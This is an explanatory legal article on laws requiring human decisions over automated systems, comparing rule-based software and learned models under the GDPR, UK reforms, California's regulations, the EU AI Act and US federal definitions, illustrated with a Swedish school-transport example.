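# Where laws requiring human decisions separate rule-based software from learned models

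## Written rules, learned models and laws that require a human decision

A human-decision requirement is a legal duty to have a person make a decision, review it or be able to overturn it. Legislators have written many such duties as governments and companies have handed decisions about benefits, bail or loans to software. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 documents from around the world that prescribe some human role when public bodies use algorithms. Of these, 23 were passed or proposed legislation.

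Some laws let a program decide alone if people wrote its rules, but require a human decision if its behaviour came from data or can change by itself. Other laws are technique-neutral, meaning that they apply in the same way whatever method the software's makers used. So anyone who runs such a system, or receives a decision from one, has to find out what sort of software it is and what sort of decision it makes, two things people often confuse.

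### A school bus, decided two ways

Sundsvall, a Swedish municipality, pays for some children's transport to school. According to Sundsvalls kommun's *Skolskjuts*, a child qualifies if the route to school is at least 2 km (up to year 3) or 3 km (years 4 to 9). The municipality measures the distance digitally from the edge of the family's plot to the entrance of the school grounds, and includes footpaths and cycle paths. A programmer can copy this almost directly into code, for example "if the pupil is in years 4 to 9 and the distance is 3 km or more, grant transport". Software like this is rule-based, meaning only that people wrote its decision rules.

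Sundsvall uses such software. Sundsvalls kommun (2021) describes a program that checks a pupil's home address, school, the distance and whether the pupil has an after-school place. A process that used to take a week at best could now take a day. An official still took every decision on upper-secondary pupils' travel after the software had prepared it, but Sundsvalls kommun (2022) announced that the software would now take those decisions too. The municipality automated decisions only where clear rules apply and the law permits it, and it published the source code.

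Now suppose that Sundsvall had no written limit, only a file of several thousand old applications from pupils in years 4 to 9, each with a distance and an official's yes or no. The officials had mostly followed a 3 km rule of thumb. A statistician could fit a formula to the file, for instance the one known as logistic regression:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bd)}}$$

Here *d* is the distance in kilometres and *p* is the estimated chance that an official would have said yes. A fitting procedure picks *a* and *b* so that the formula reproduces the old answers as closely as possible. Suppose it picks *a* = −8.4 and *b* = 3. Then *p* reaches one half at 8.4 ÷ 3 = 2.8 km, so software that grants whenever *p* is at least one half will grant at 2.8 km or more.

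Nobody chose the 2.8 km cutoff, which resulted from fitting the formula to past decisions in which officials had approved some children who lived nearer than 3 km, perhaps because of a dangerous road. (Sundsvall's actual rules also let officials treat all the pupils of one compact neighbourhood alike, even if a few live slightly too near.) The data included the distances but not the officials' reasons, so the exceptions slightly lowered the cutoff for every child. The fitted formula therefore gives a bus pass to a child who lives 2.9 km away along a quiet footpath, whom the written rule would refuse.

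The fitted formula is a learned model, meaning software that takes its decision rule from data. Learned models range from this formula, which has two numbers, to large language models, which produce text and have billions of them. In daily use, both bus programs compare a distance with a cut-off, but the cut-offs differ in origin and meaning. The written limit defines what a pupil is entitled to, while the fitted one estimates what officials would have done.

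### Five properties that people run together

When people call a system "just rules" or "AI", they have several things in mind, including who wrote the rule. That can be hard to tell from the outside. A scorecard, for example, is a table that gives points for facts about a person, and the total is compared with a cut-off. A committee can choose the points at a meeting, or a statistician can fit them to past cases. The two printed tables may look identical, so one has to ask how the points were set.

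Learned models also differ in whether they keep changing after they are put to use. If the municipality fits its formula once and freezes the cut-off at 2.8 km, it has a locked model, a learned model that doesn't change while in use. If the program refits itself every month on the latest decisions, it is a self-revising system, and the cut-off might move from 2.8 km in August to 2.6 km in January without any official changing it. Written rules can change too, but only when a person changes them.

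Determinism does not separate written rules from learned models, though many people think it does. A system is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input. A neural network, which is a learned model made of many layers of simple arithmetic, can be deterministic once training has stopped, because its numbers no longer change. The same input then gives the same result, apart from tiny rounding differences that can arise between machines or runs. Larger variation arises when somebody deliberately adds chance, as operators of language models often do. Sundsvalls kommun's *Transparens i beslut som fattas av en AI-tjänst* (2023) reproduces the log of a service that answers residents' questions, in this case about a preschool's opening hours. The log records the question, the model's name and a "temperature" of 0.4. Temperature sets how much chance affects the choice of each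 next word, and at zero the program always takes the word it ranks highest. Written rules can also include chance, as in "if more pupils apply than the bus has seats, draw names", which is rule-based but not deterministic.

Traceability, meaning whether someone can reconstruct why a particular result came out, does not match authorship neatly either. Anyone can trace the fitted bus formula, since 2.9 is more than 2.8. But an engineer can record every multiplication in a network with millions of numbers and still have nothing that a parent would accept as a reason. People can also struggle to see how a written rule produced its result, as in two disputes that did not involve a learned model. In *London Borough of Ealing (23 014 783)*, a Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman decision on a complaint against an English council, the mother had apparently measured the journey to school by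 car and the council had measured it on foot. The ombudsman thought the council might have avoided the confusion by explaining its route. The ombudsman's *Herefordshire Council (25 011 224)* records that a father disputed a result from the routing software that Herefordshire, another English council, uses to find each child's nearest suitable school.

The remaining property, whether the decision calls for discretion, belongs to the decision rather than the software. It needs a longer discussion.

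### Rules and discretion

Discretion is a decision-maker's legal freedom to choose between outcomes after weighing the individual case. Green contrasts rules, which have clear definitions and consequences and so promote consistency, with standards, which give officials discretion to respond to the person concerned. Judges, teachers and social workers have to treat everyone equally and also treat each case on its merits. Doing more of one means doing less of the other, and no balance between them is objectively right.

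Sundsvall's transport regulations combine fixed rules with human judgment. The distance limits are rules, but a child who lives too near to qualify under them can still get transport because of a dangerous road, a disability or another special circumstance. The regulations set no numerical test for whether a road is too dangerous. The municipality's transport coordinator assesses the road and consults a traffic engineer if the case is difficult.

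A public body can turn this kind of judgement into a rule. In the Finnish municipality of Korsholm, an assessment programme gives each stretch of road a risk value, and the road counts as too dangerous at 200 for pupils in years 1 to 3 and at 240 for years 4 to 6 (*Right to school transportation*). Somebody still had to judge how much danger is too much for a seven-year-old, but they did it once, in advance, for all seven-year-olds. Ferrari Zumbini (2026) describes a general trend of administrations exercising discretion beforehand, through the design of their algorithms, and concludes that the classic division between binding acts (where the law dictates the outcome) and discretionary ones is no longer adequate. That may well be right as a description, but statutes still use the division, so anyone who has to classify a system must still apply it.

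An authority also may not always decide cases in advance. In the Ealing case the child lived less than three miles from school, and the ombudsman accepted that the council could conclude that the mother was able to arrange for someone to walk with the child. The council still had to show that it had decided on the circumstances of the case and had "not applied a blanket policy". The output of a program that compares a distance with three miles cannot show that. A learned model might give finer-grained answers, but one like the bus formula uses only the facts that its designers thought to collect. Green argues that algorithms in general, including learned ones, follow predetermined decision rules and cannot adapt on the spot to an unusual case. That claim was safer in 2021 than it is now, when a language model can read and respond to a parent's letter about an unlit road. Better models alone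 cannot settle the legal question of whether this counts as the weighing that the law expects of an official.

### Three forms of the requirement

The European Union's Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders and taxi drivers. It contains all three forms that a requirement for a human decision can take.

The strictest requirement is that only a person may decide. Under Article 10(5) of the directive, a person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that harms the worker as much, so software may flag an account but not close it.

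A weaker form lets the software decide first and gives the affected person a right to human review. If an app refuses to pay a rider for a job, Article 11 entitles the rider to a written statement of reasons. The platform has to review the decision only if the rider asks, and it then has two weeks to reply in writing.

The third form is supervision of the system in use. Article 10 requires platforms to oversee the effect of automated decisions on workers and to evaluate that effect at least every two years. The staff who do this need not see every decision, but they must have the competence, training and authority to override the software, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so.

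None of these provisions distinguishes written rules from learned models. The directive is also not yet national law in most member states. All but four missed the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*.

Other laws rely mainly on one form of human involvement. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Canada's directive on automated decisions by federal bodies requires a human to make the final decision at its two highest impact levels. The United Kingdom relies largely on review. Since its 2025 reform of data protection law, according to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), organisations may by default let software make significant decisions alone unless these are based on especially sensitive data, but the person affected must be able to contest the result and obtain human intervention.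 The EU's AI Act relies on supervision. According to *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on software for allocating humanitarian aid, the Act classes systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk and requires effective human oversight of them.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes a person who decides from a person who supervises by asking whether the decision can go through without them. When someone is "in the loop", nothing happens until they act. An overseer is "on the loop", which means that decisions go out by default but the overseer can step in. An employee who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without looking, is therefore in the loop but isn't providing oversight.

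That employee does not provide what the law calls meaningful human involvement, which is review by a person with the authority, information and time to reach a different result. A decision with legal or similarly serious effects is solely automated if no person took a meaningful part in it, even if people clicked through it.

### May this system decide this case alone?

Whether a program can decide alone depends on the case as well as the program, as Sundsvall's younger pupils show. If a child in year 5 lives 3.4 km from school and has no after-school place, the written rule favours the child and leaves little for an official to weigh. If the child lives 2.5 km away, the distance rule yields a refusal, but somebody must first consider whether the road is dangerous or the child has a disability. The same program could therefore be fit to grant applications alone but not to refuse them. The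 laboratory behind *AllotNet* adopted this distinction for its aid software, which may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own".

To answer the question for a real system, it saves work to go in this order:

1. Find the law that governs the decision and what triggers its requirement for a human. The trigger may be the effect on the person, the kind of software, the presence of discretion, or some mixture. If the kind of software plays no part in it, skip the next two steps.
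2. Classify the software. Did people write the decision rule, or did a procedure fit it to data?
3. Check whether the software can change its own rule while in use, and who has to approve a change.
4. Ask whether this case calls for discretion, including under any exception that the software does not check.
5. If the law does require a person, establish which form the requirement takes, and whether the person who fills the role can trace the software's result well enough, and has the time and standing, to reach a different one.

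## Finding what triggers the requirement for a human

The first step is to find the words that trigger the requirement for a human in the law that governs the decision. These words may describe how the software was built, what kind of decision it makes, or what part a person played in the result.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for programs that meet its definition of an "AI system", so the requirement depends on how the software was made. Other laws base the requirement on the kind of decision. Under the Platform Work Directive, a person must decide whether to suspend a rider's account, because suspension is harmful to the rider. Some administrative laws allow full automation only where an official would have had no discretion. If a law uses phrases such as "solely automated" or "without human involvement", the requirement depends on the person's role in the decision.

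Many laws combine these triggers. The AI Act's oversight duty applies only to AI systems with a use that the Act classes as high-risk. Data protection laws usually don't require a human for trivial decisions, such as which film to recommend. Once a decision is serious enough, the test under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its British successor and California's regulations on automated decisions is whether a person took a real part in it. How the software was built doesn't affect that test, apart from one odd passage in British draft guidance.

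### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The lawyer Thomas Helbing, in *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, reads this right as a prohibition in principle, which would mean a company can't make such decisions and wait for somebody to object. Ireland's data protection regulator takes a similar line in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, telling the public that the law permits such processing only under one of the article's exceptions.

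The GDPR does not define "decision". The EU's Court of Justice read the word broadly in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, holding that a credit score can itself be the decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

The word "solely" triggers the requirement for a human. Taken literally, it would let a company avoid the article by having a clerk press a key. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, applied the same wording for years and never read it that way. In *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, the ICO notes that its guidance under the old Article 22 already required active involvement and not a "rubber stamp".

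The decision must also have a legal or "similarly significant" effect. A legal effect changes someone's rights or status, as a refused benefit, a tax bill or a fine does. The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives recruitment without meaningful human involvement and the automatic refusal of online credit as examples of similarly significant effects. The guidance interprets British law, but the phrase is the same in both texts.

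Even if all these elements are present, Article 22(2) lets software decide alone when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has given explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) entitles the person at least to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises the decision must contain its own suitable safeguards. If the decision is based on especially sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, software may decide alone only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and safeguards are again required.

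Whether Article 22 applies doesn't depend on the technique. Suppose one letting company uses a spreadsheet formula to refuse anyone who earns less than three times the rent, and another uses a neural network trained on former tenants' payment records. Both refuse people a home without anyone looking at the case, so the article applies to both, and each company needs an exception and has to provide the safeguards. The article would apply to neither if an employee with the power to approve applications examined each one and didn't simply follow the program's output.

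In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The new text would replace the "right not to be subject" with a statement of when organisations may take solely automated decisions. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have taken the decision, which bears on a long dispute over what "necessary" means. Neither the current text nor the proposed one distinguishes between types of software. The proposal has no legal effect until the European Parliament and the Council adopt it. The consolidated GDPR for the date of a decision shows which version of the contract exception applies.

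### The British test of meaningful human involvement

The UK kept its own copy of the GDPR when it left the EU, under the original title, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in that copy with Articles 22A to 22D. A statutory instrument, *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6)* (2026), brought the new articles into force on 5 February 2026 and kept the old safeguards for earlier decisions.

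Article 22A, unlike the EU text, defines a solely automated decision, as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their reliability or health. Profiling need not involve machine learning, since a scorecard can profile people even if a committee set all its point values.

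The bigger change is that automation is now allowed by default. The old article allowed solely automated decisions only under an exception, but the new ones require an exception only for decisions that use sensitive data. An organisation also may not base a solely automated decision on a "recognised legitimate interest", one of a set of purposes that the law approves in advance. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them make representations, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. With Parliament's approval, ministers may also change which decisions count as solely automated, by making regulations declaring that a given type of case does or does not involve a human meaningfully.

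The Act does not describe a competent reviewer, but the ICO's draft does. The reviewer should have the training to understand "the system's logic, outputs, limitations, and risks", take account of the data behind the decision, and have the discretion and authority to alter the decision. The reviewer has to do this for every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave the unchecked decisions without human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as human involvement.

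The ICO's examples help with borderline cases. In one, a bank's program decides on its own whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and an employee looks at a case only if the customer challenges the outcome. The decision is solely automated because human review after a decision is a safeguard, not involvement in making it. The ICO does find meaningful human involvement in another example, where a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning.

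The draft guidance is the regulator's interpretation and does not bind the courts. The ICO consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May 2026. The guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The law firm Burges Salmon expected the code before the end of the year (*Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, 2026).

### A British exemption for simple rules

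Under the ICO's draft, a system makes a decision only if it evaluates or analyses personal information, rather than "just applying a rule that a human has already set". The ICO gives the example of a business that chooses in advance which payment cards to take. When the till rejects a card, it is only applying a decision a human made. By contrast, the ICO says a lettings platform's software does make a decision when it weighs a person's letting history, landlords' ratings and payment behaviour.

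The letting company with the spreadsheet falls somewhere between these examples. A person set its income rule beforehand, as with the cards, but the rule measures the applicant's own finances, and they may lose a home because of the result. Much of the ICO's other guidance suggests that this is a decision. According to *What is ADM?* (2026), another chapter of the draft, a system can fall under the provisions without any complex algorithm or AI. The ICO also refuses to count a system's designer as a reviewer. If writing a rule always made its author the decision-maker, the designer would count as the human involved after all, under the definition of "decision". The exemption makes most sense for rules that barely touch on the individual, so a company that refuses people housing by formula would be unwise to rely on it.

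Even on a generous reading, the exemption depends on who adopted the rule. A statistician's formula produced the 2.8 km cut-off for the school bus and nobody chose it, so an English council that used it unchanged could hardly say that a human had already set the rule. If councillors looked at the figure and voted to make it their policy, the council arguably could say so, although the number would have come from the same data.

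### California's regulations

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) regulates how businesses, not public authorities, handle personal information. Its rules on automated decisions are part of a larger package that took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the agency's page *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the automated-decision rules, according to the agency's announcement, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

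The rules cover technology that processes personal information and replaces human decision-making, either entirely or in substance. It does so in substance when a business acts on the technology's output without human involvement. *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* (2025), by the law firm Faegre Drinker, quotes the test for human involvement. The reviewer must "know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision", analyse that output together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

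The Californian wording requires the reviewer to know less than the British draft does. Someone who knows that a score of 640 means a moderate risk, and what to do about it, may satisfy it without knowing how the program arrived at 640. The ICO also wants the reviewer to understand the system's logic. That is easy with a spreadsheet formula but hard with a large neural network, so a test that doesn't mention the technique can still be harder to pass with a learned model.

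An earlier Californian draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. The agency explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) that it narrowed the definition to focus on riskier uses, simplify matters for businesses and align more closely with other jurisdictions. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), an American advocacy group, had objected to the narrower wording, arguing that people tend to over-rely on automated systems, so a law that excludes tools which merely assist a human ignores how such decisions are made. The objection has force against any law of this type, because such a law gives organisations a reason to add a person even if that person doesn't improve the decisions. The three-part test answers the objection only if somebody checks that reviewers actually do the analysis.

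California's drafting history also shows that the technique matters little there. The agency deleted its definition of artificial intelligence because the rules no longer used the term. When a commenter asked the agency to put AI back into the definition of the technology, it replied in *FSOR Appendix B* that the rules apply to any technology that replaces human decision-making, including when it "leverages AI".

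Spreadsheets are not automatically exempt either. The *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) gave two examples about promotions. In the first, a business runs a regression in a spreadsheet to find what its best managers have in common, then looks for the same traits among junior staff to identify whom it will promote. The draft counted this as automated decision-making. In the second, which did not count, a manager uses a spreadsheet to add up evaluation scores and then considers the totals when deciding on promotions. The first example uses a learned model and the second a written rule, but the draft's stated reason for covering the regression was that it replaced a human decision. The agency later cut the examples as unnecessary. The law firm Kegler Brown explains that under the final rules, tools such as spreadsheets and firewalls fall outside the definition only if they do not replace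 human decision-making.

The rules apply to decisions that provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. The agency made an exception for housing decisions that depend only on whether a home is vacant and the payment has gone through. The exception deals with much the same problem as the ICO's payment cards, but it specifies a harmless decision instead of depending on who set the rule, so there is less to dispute.

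A business that lets software make a covered decision alone must assess the risks and notify people beforehand. It must also let them opt out and, on request, explain the program's logic and the outcome in their case. The business can avoid offering the opt-out by, for example, letting people appeal to a human.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

An organisation can remove a decision from the scope of Article 22 and the British and Californian rules by giving a capable person a real say in it. Doing so does not take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk class. The European Commission explained why in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published for consultation in May 2026.

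Annex III of the Act lists uses such as judging eligibility for essential public benefits. According to paragraph 70 of the draft, whether a system is classified as high-risk depends only on whether its intended purpose includes a listed use. Having a human in the process does not change that purpose and therefore "has no effect on the classification". Human oversight is one of the duties that apply once a system is classified as high-risk.

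Under paragraph 71, the provider may exempt a listed system that does no profiling if the system meets one of four conditions. The provider is the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. A person's role can help prove that the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or only improves work that a human has already finished. But the provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

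A benefits office might use an AI system to recommend which claimants qualify, while a caseworker studies each file and decides. If the caseworker really makes the decisions, Article 22 probably does not apply, but the system is still high-risk. An AI system that only sorts incoming documents by type might not be high-risk. Splitting the recommending system into modules that are each harmless alone would not change its classification, because the Commission would assess them together if their joint output materially influences individual decisions.

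All this applies only if the office's program is an AI system as the Act defines it. If the program only applied eligibility rules that officials had written, the provider might never need to consider paragraph 70.

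## Classifying the software: the European and American definitions of AI

Whether the benefits office's program is an AI system depends on Article 3(1) of the AI Act. The definition has applied since 2 February 2025, and the EU's 2026 amendments to the Act left it unchanged. It has seven elements. An AI system:

1. runs on a machine,
2. works with some degree of autonomy,
3. may adapt after deployment,
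4. has objectives, whether or not anyone has stated them,
5. infers from its input how to generate outputs,
6. gives outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions,
7. can influence a physical or virtual environment through those outputs.

Most of these elements exclude almost no software, because all software runs on a machine and nearly all of it influences something. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (version of 29 July 2025) also require very little autonomy. Under paragraph 18, a program is autonomous enough if a person types in the facts and the program then produces the output by itself.

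Under paragraph 23, adaptiveness, meaning software's ability to change its own rule while in use, is optional because the Act says only that a system "may" adapt. A locked model, which lacks this ability, can therefore be an AI system.

The remaining condition is inference, which the Commission calls a "key, indispensable condition". Under paragraph 29, "infers how to generate outputs" refers to the building phase, when developers use techniques that let the system derive its own way of getting from input to output. This differs from the everyday sense, in which a tax calculator infers a tax bill from an income. The school-bus formula was derived in the Commission's sense when the fitting procedure picked its two numbers, but Sundsvall's real program was not, because people had already written down the 3 km limit.

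Most of the difficulty in classifying rule-based software under the Act comes from an apparent contradiction in Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. The recital excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons", which seems to confirm that the test is who wrote the rules. But it also names machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as the two families of technique that make inference possible. The latter draw conclusions from knowledge that human experts have encoded, so people write the rules there too. Data Protection Report, a blog of the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, called this a contradiction in February 2025.

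### A tax calculator, a medical expert system and a chess program

In a country that taxes income above €12,000 at 20%, a tax calculator that receives an income of €30,000 subtracts €12,000 and returns 20% of the rest, €3,600. Paragraph 46 of the Commission's guidelines excludes "basic data processing", which means following fixed rules that humans programmed, without learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. Its examples include ordinary spreadsheets and a database query for everyone who bought a certain product last month. The guidelines do not mention tax calculators, but this one does nothing that a spreadsheet couldn't do, so it is not AI, and neither is Sundsvall's distance check.

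A medical expert system is harder to classify. Doctors write their knowledge as separate rules, such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis" and "if you suspect meningitis and nothing makes it unsafe, recommend a lumbar puncture". A general-purpose program, the inference engine, finds rules whose conditions match the facts about the patient, adds their conclusions to those facts, and repeats this until no further rule applies. Although doctors wrote every rule, nobody wrote down the full sequence of steps from this patient's symptoms to the lumbar puncture. Paragraph 39 gives early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a "prominent example" of AI.

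But a programmer could treat the tax law in the same way, with one rule making income above €12,000 taxable and another setting the rate. The engine would chain the two rules and also arrive at €3,600. The two calculators would give the same result for every taxpayer. Yet paragraph 46 excludes only programs that don't use "logic-based inference", so the second calculator might be AI while the first is not. It is hard to see how human oversight of only one of them would help a taxpayer.

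Paragraph 55 adds to the confusion by mentioning "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ from those in paragraph 39.

Under the Act itself, software can count as AI without being a learned model. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, added an annex that sorts AI systems into types, including "expert and knowledge-based systems", so that authorities know which certification bodies are competent to assess them. The amended Article 10(6) also sets data requirements for high-risk systems developed without training a model, which would be pointless if the definition covered only learned models. So a company that sells a diagnostic expert system can't avoid the Act just by arguing that doctors wrote all the rules. The annex does not show which expert systems qualify, though, because it covers only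 those that already meet the definition.

Paragraph 48 of the Commission's guidelines excludes "classical heuristics" from the definition of AI. These are experience-based methods for finding a good answer when the exact one is impractical to find. The paragraph's example is a traditional chess program that uses the minimax algorithm. The program looks some moves ahead and scores each position with a formula that a programmer chose, perhaps nine points for a queen and one for a pawn. It then scores each move as if the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. If the replies to one move lead to scores of +3 and −5, that move scores −5. If the replies to another lead to 0 and +1, that move scores 0, so the program plays the second.

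No programmer specified the move for that position. The chess program found it by searching, much as the expert system found its advice by chaining rules, and paragraph 39 lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques of AI. But a specific example should probably outweigh a general list, in which case the chess program is not AI. It would become AI if the programmer replaced the hand-picked points with scores learned from past games, even though the search would stay the same. The classification matters little for a chess program, but the same doubt affects software that searches a map for a child's shortest route to school.

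### Predictors that are too simple to count

Paragraphs 49 to 51 exclude some software that does learn from data. A shop might forecast tomorrow's sales as the average of its past sales, *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. That average is the value of *m* that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - m)^2$$

A fitting procedure that minimizes squared error and can choose only one number will choose the average. In that sense, the shop's forecast is a learned model with a single parameter. The European Commission accepts that such a system may technically rely on machine learning, but excludes it from its definition of AI "due to its performance", because a basic statistical rule can do as well. Its other examples include forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average and estimating how long a support request will take from the average time earlier requests took.

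Performance is an odd criterion for deciding whether software counts as AI. Suppose a company trains a large neural network to predict how long each claimant will stay out of work, and the network is no more accurate than the average for all claimants. Read literally, paragraph 49 exempts the network, and improving its accuracy would bring it under the Act. A court would probably avoid that reading, since a useless prediction can harm a claimant at least as much as a good one. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights organisation, calls performance an "excuse" for leaving AI techniques out.

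The scope of the exemption is also unclear. The average has one fitted number and the bus formula has two, but the bus formula is a logistic regression. The status of that method under another paragraph of the guidelines is disputed, mainly because lenders use it. Data Protection Report found no clear line between "basic" and "advanced" methods.

### Looking for a principle

Whether people wrote the rules does not explain the Commission's examples, since expert systems count as AI although people wrote their rules, and averages do not although they come from data. The blog Data Protection Report considered whether the test might be complexity, with basic rules outside the definition and complex ones inside it, whoever wrote them. But the Commission excludes the chess program, and programs of that kind can be extremely complex. The blog concluded that the examples "lack an obvious underlying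 logic", which seems right. The blog and the ICCL were commenting on the February 2025 version, but the Commission kept the passages they criticised when it adopted the July text.

The Commission comes closest to an answer in paragraph 6 of the guidelines, which warns against applying the definition "mechanically" and says each system should be assessed on its specific characteristics. Paragraph 62 rules out exhaustive lists. This is reasonable for a definition that has to cover techniques not yet invented, but it is less useful to a council with forty programs to classify, because two careful lawyers could disagree about the same expert system without either misreading the text. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. More than a year after the guidelines first appeared, banks still found it hard to tell which of their systems qualify, according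 to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026).

A company can set aside its word processors straight away. For most other programs, Data Protection Report recommends checking whether the Act regulates the use before arguing about whether the program is AI. If the use is not regulated, the company does not need to settle that question. If the use is on the high-risk list and the program is an expert system, the cautious course is to assume that it is AI.

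### The American federal exclusion

The definition of AI that US federal agencies use comes much closer to testing only whether humans wrote the rules. It appears in M-25-21, the current memorandum on agencies' use of AI from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office. M-25-21 replaced M-24-10 in 2025, as the Federation of American Scientists notes. The definition excludes systems whose behaviour comes only from human-defined rules. It gives the example of robotic process automation, which is software that repeats a clerk's routine steps, such as copying figures between forms. It also excludes systems that learn only by repeating an observed practice exactly.

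The memorandum does not exclude any system, even a simple predictor, from its definition of AI for having few parameters, using a simple type of model or learning from little data. The American column applies the memorandum's wording to the examples in this table, which the memorandum does not discuss.

| System | Source of its behaviour | EU guidelines | US federal agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculator | Written rules | Not AI | Not AI |
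| Medical expert system | Written rules and an inference engine | Usually AI | Probably not AI |
| Chess program with hand-picked scores | Written rules and search | Probably not AI | Probably not AI |
| Forecast that repeats the average | Data | Not AI | Probably AI |
| Locked neural network | Data | AI | AI |

The European definition covers the expert system but not the average, and the American definition does the reverse. A company that sells the same diagnostic expert system to a public hospital in Lyon and a US veterans' hospital may therefore have to treat it as AI only in Lyon.

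As in Europe, a requirement for human involvement depends on whether the software counts as AI. Agencies must arrange suitable human oversight for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects, such as on access to housing, credit or government services. They must also give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. The memorandum doesn't require a review or an appeal when an agency refuses a benefit using only hand-written rules, although other laws may still provide an appeal.

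The American test is easier to apply, but someone still has to find out where the rules came from. Suppose officials wrote thirty-nine eligibility rules and a statistician fitted a fortieth, a cut-off for suspicious claims. The American definition excludes a system only if all its behaviour comes from human-defined rules, and Recital 12 uses the word "solely", so that one cut-off could bring the whole program within either definition.

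### What follows from being an AI system

Under the EU Act, classifying software as AI has few legal consequences by itself. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements. The heavy duties, including human oversight under Article 14, apply to high-risk systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is through product safety law, which applies if the system is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product. The second is through Annex III, the list of sensitive uses. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives examples such as scoring exams, sorting CVs, and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. The annex also covers certain uses in public benefits, law enforcement, migration and the courts.

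The exemption for listed systems that do no profiling is in Article 6(3). To use it, the provider has to show that the system does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment.
- It prepares for an assessment that a person will make.

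The system also must not materially influence the outcome of the decision. According to DLA Piper, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems would allow tasks such as putting CVs into a standard structure, detecting duplicates and planning interviews. Ranking candidates would not qualify. The draft treats the four conditions as exhaustive and reads them narrowly, according to *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*, a summary by the law firm William Fry.

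How the software works matters only in deciding whether it meets the definition of AI. After that, everything depends on its task, including this exemption. A large language model that sorts the benefits office's post may qualify for the exemption, while an expert system with fifty rules that works out who is entitled to support probably won't.

A provider that relies on Article 6(3) decides for itself that the exemption applies. It must document its assessment before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to national authorities if they ask. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register, which the European Parliament and Council called crucial for public accountability. Without registration, outsiders would be unlikely to discover that a provider had exempted itself.

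The draft guidelines on high-risk systems are less settled than those on the definition. The European Commission published them on 19 May 2026, and the consultation ran until 23 July. The newsletter *Draft high-risk guidelines*, from EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of 2026 as the target for adoption. Anyone relying on the draft should therefore check for a final text, which will also not be binding.

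### When the high-risk duties start

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set their start at 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2027 for regulated products, and older guides still give those dates. The amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

The delay happened mainly because the technical standards were not ready. A provider that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the Act, but the European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that one standard, on quality management, came out that month and the rest were still in development.

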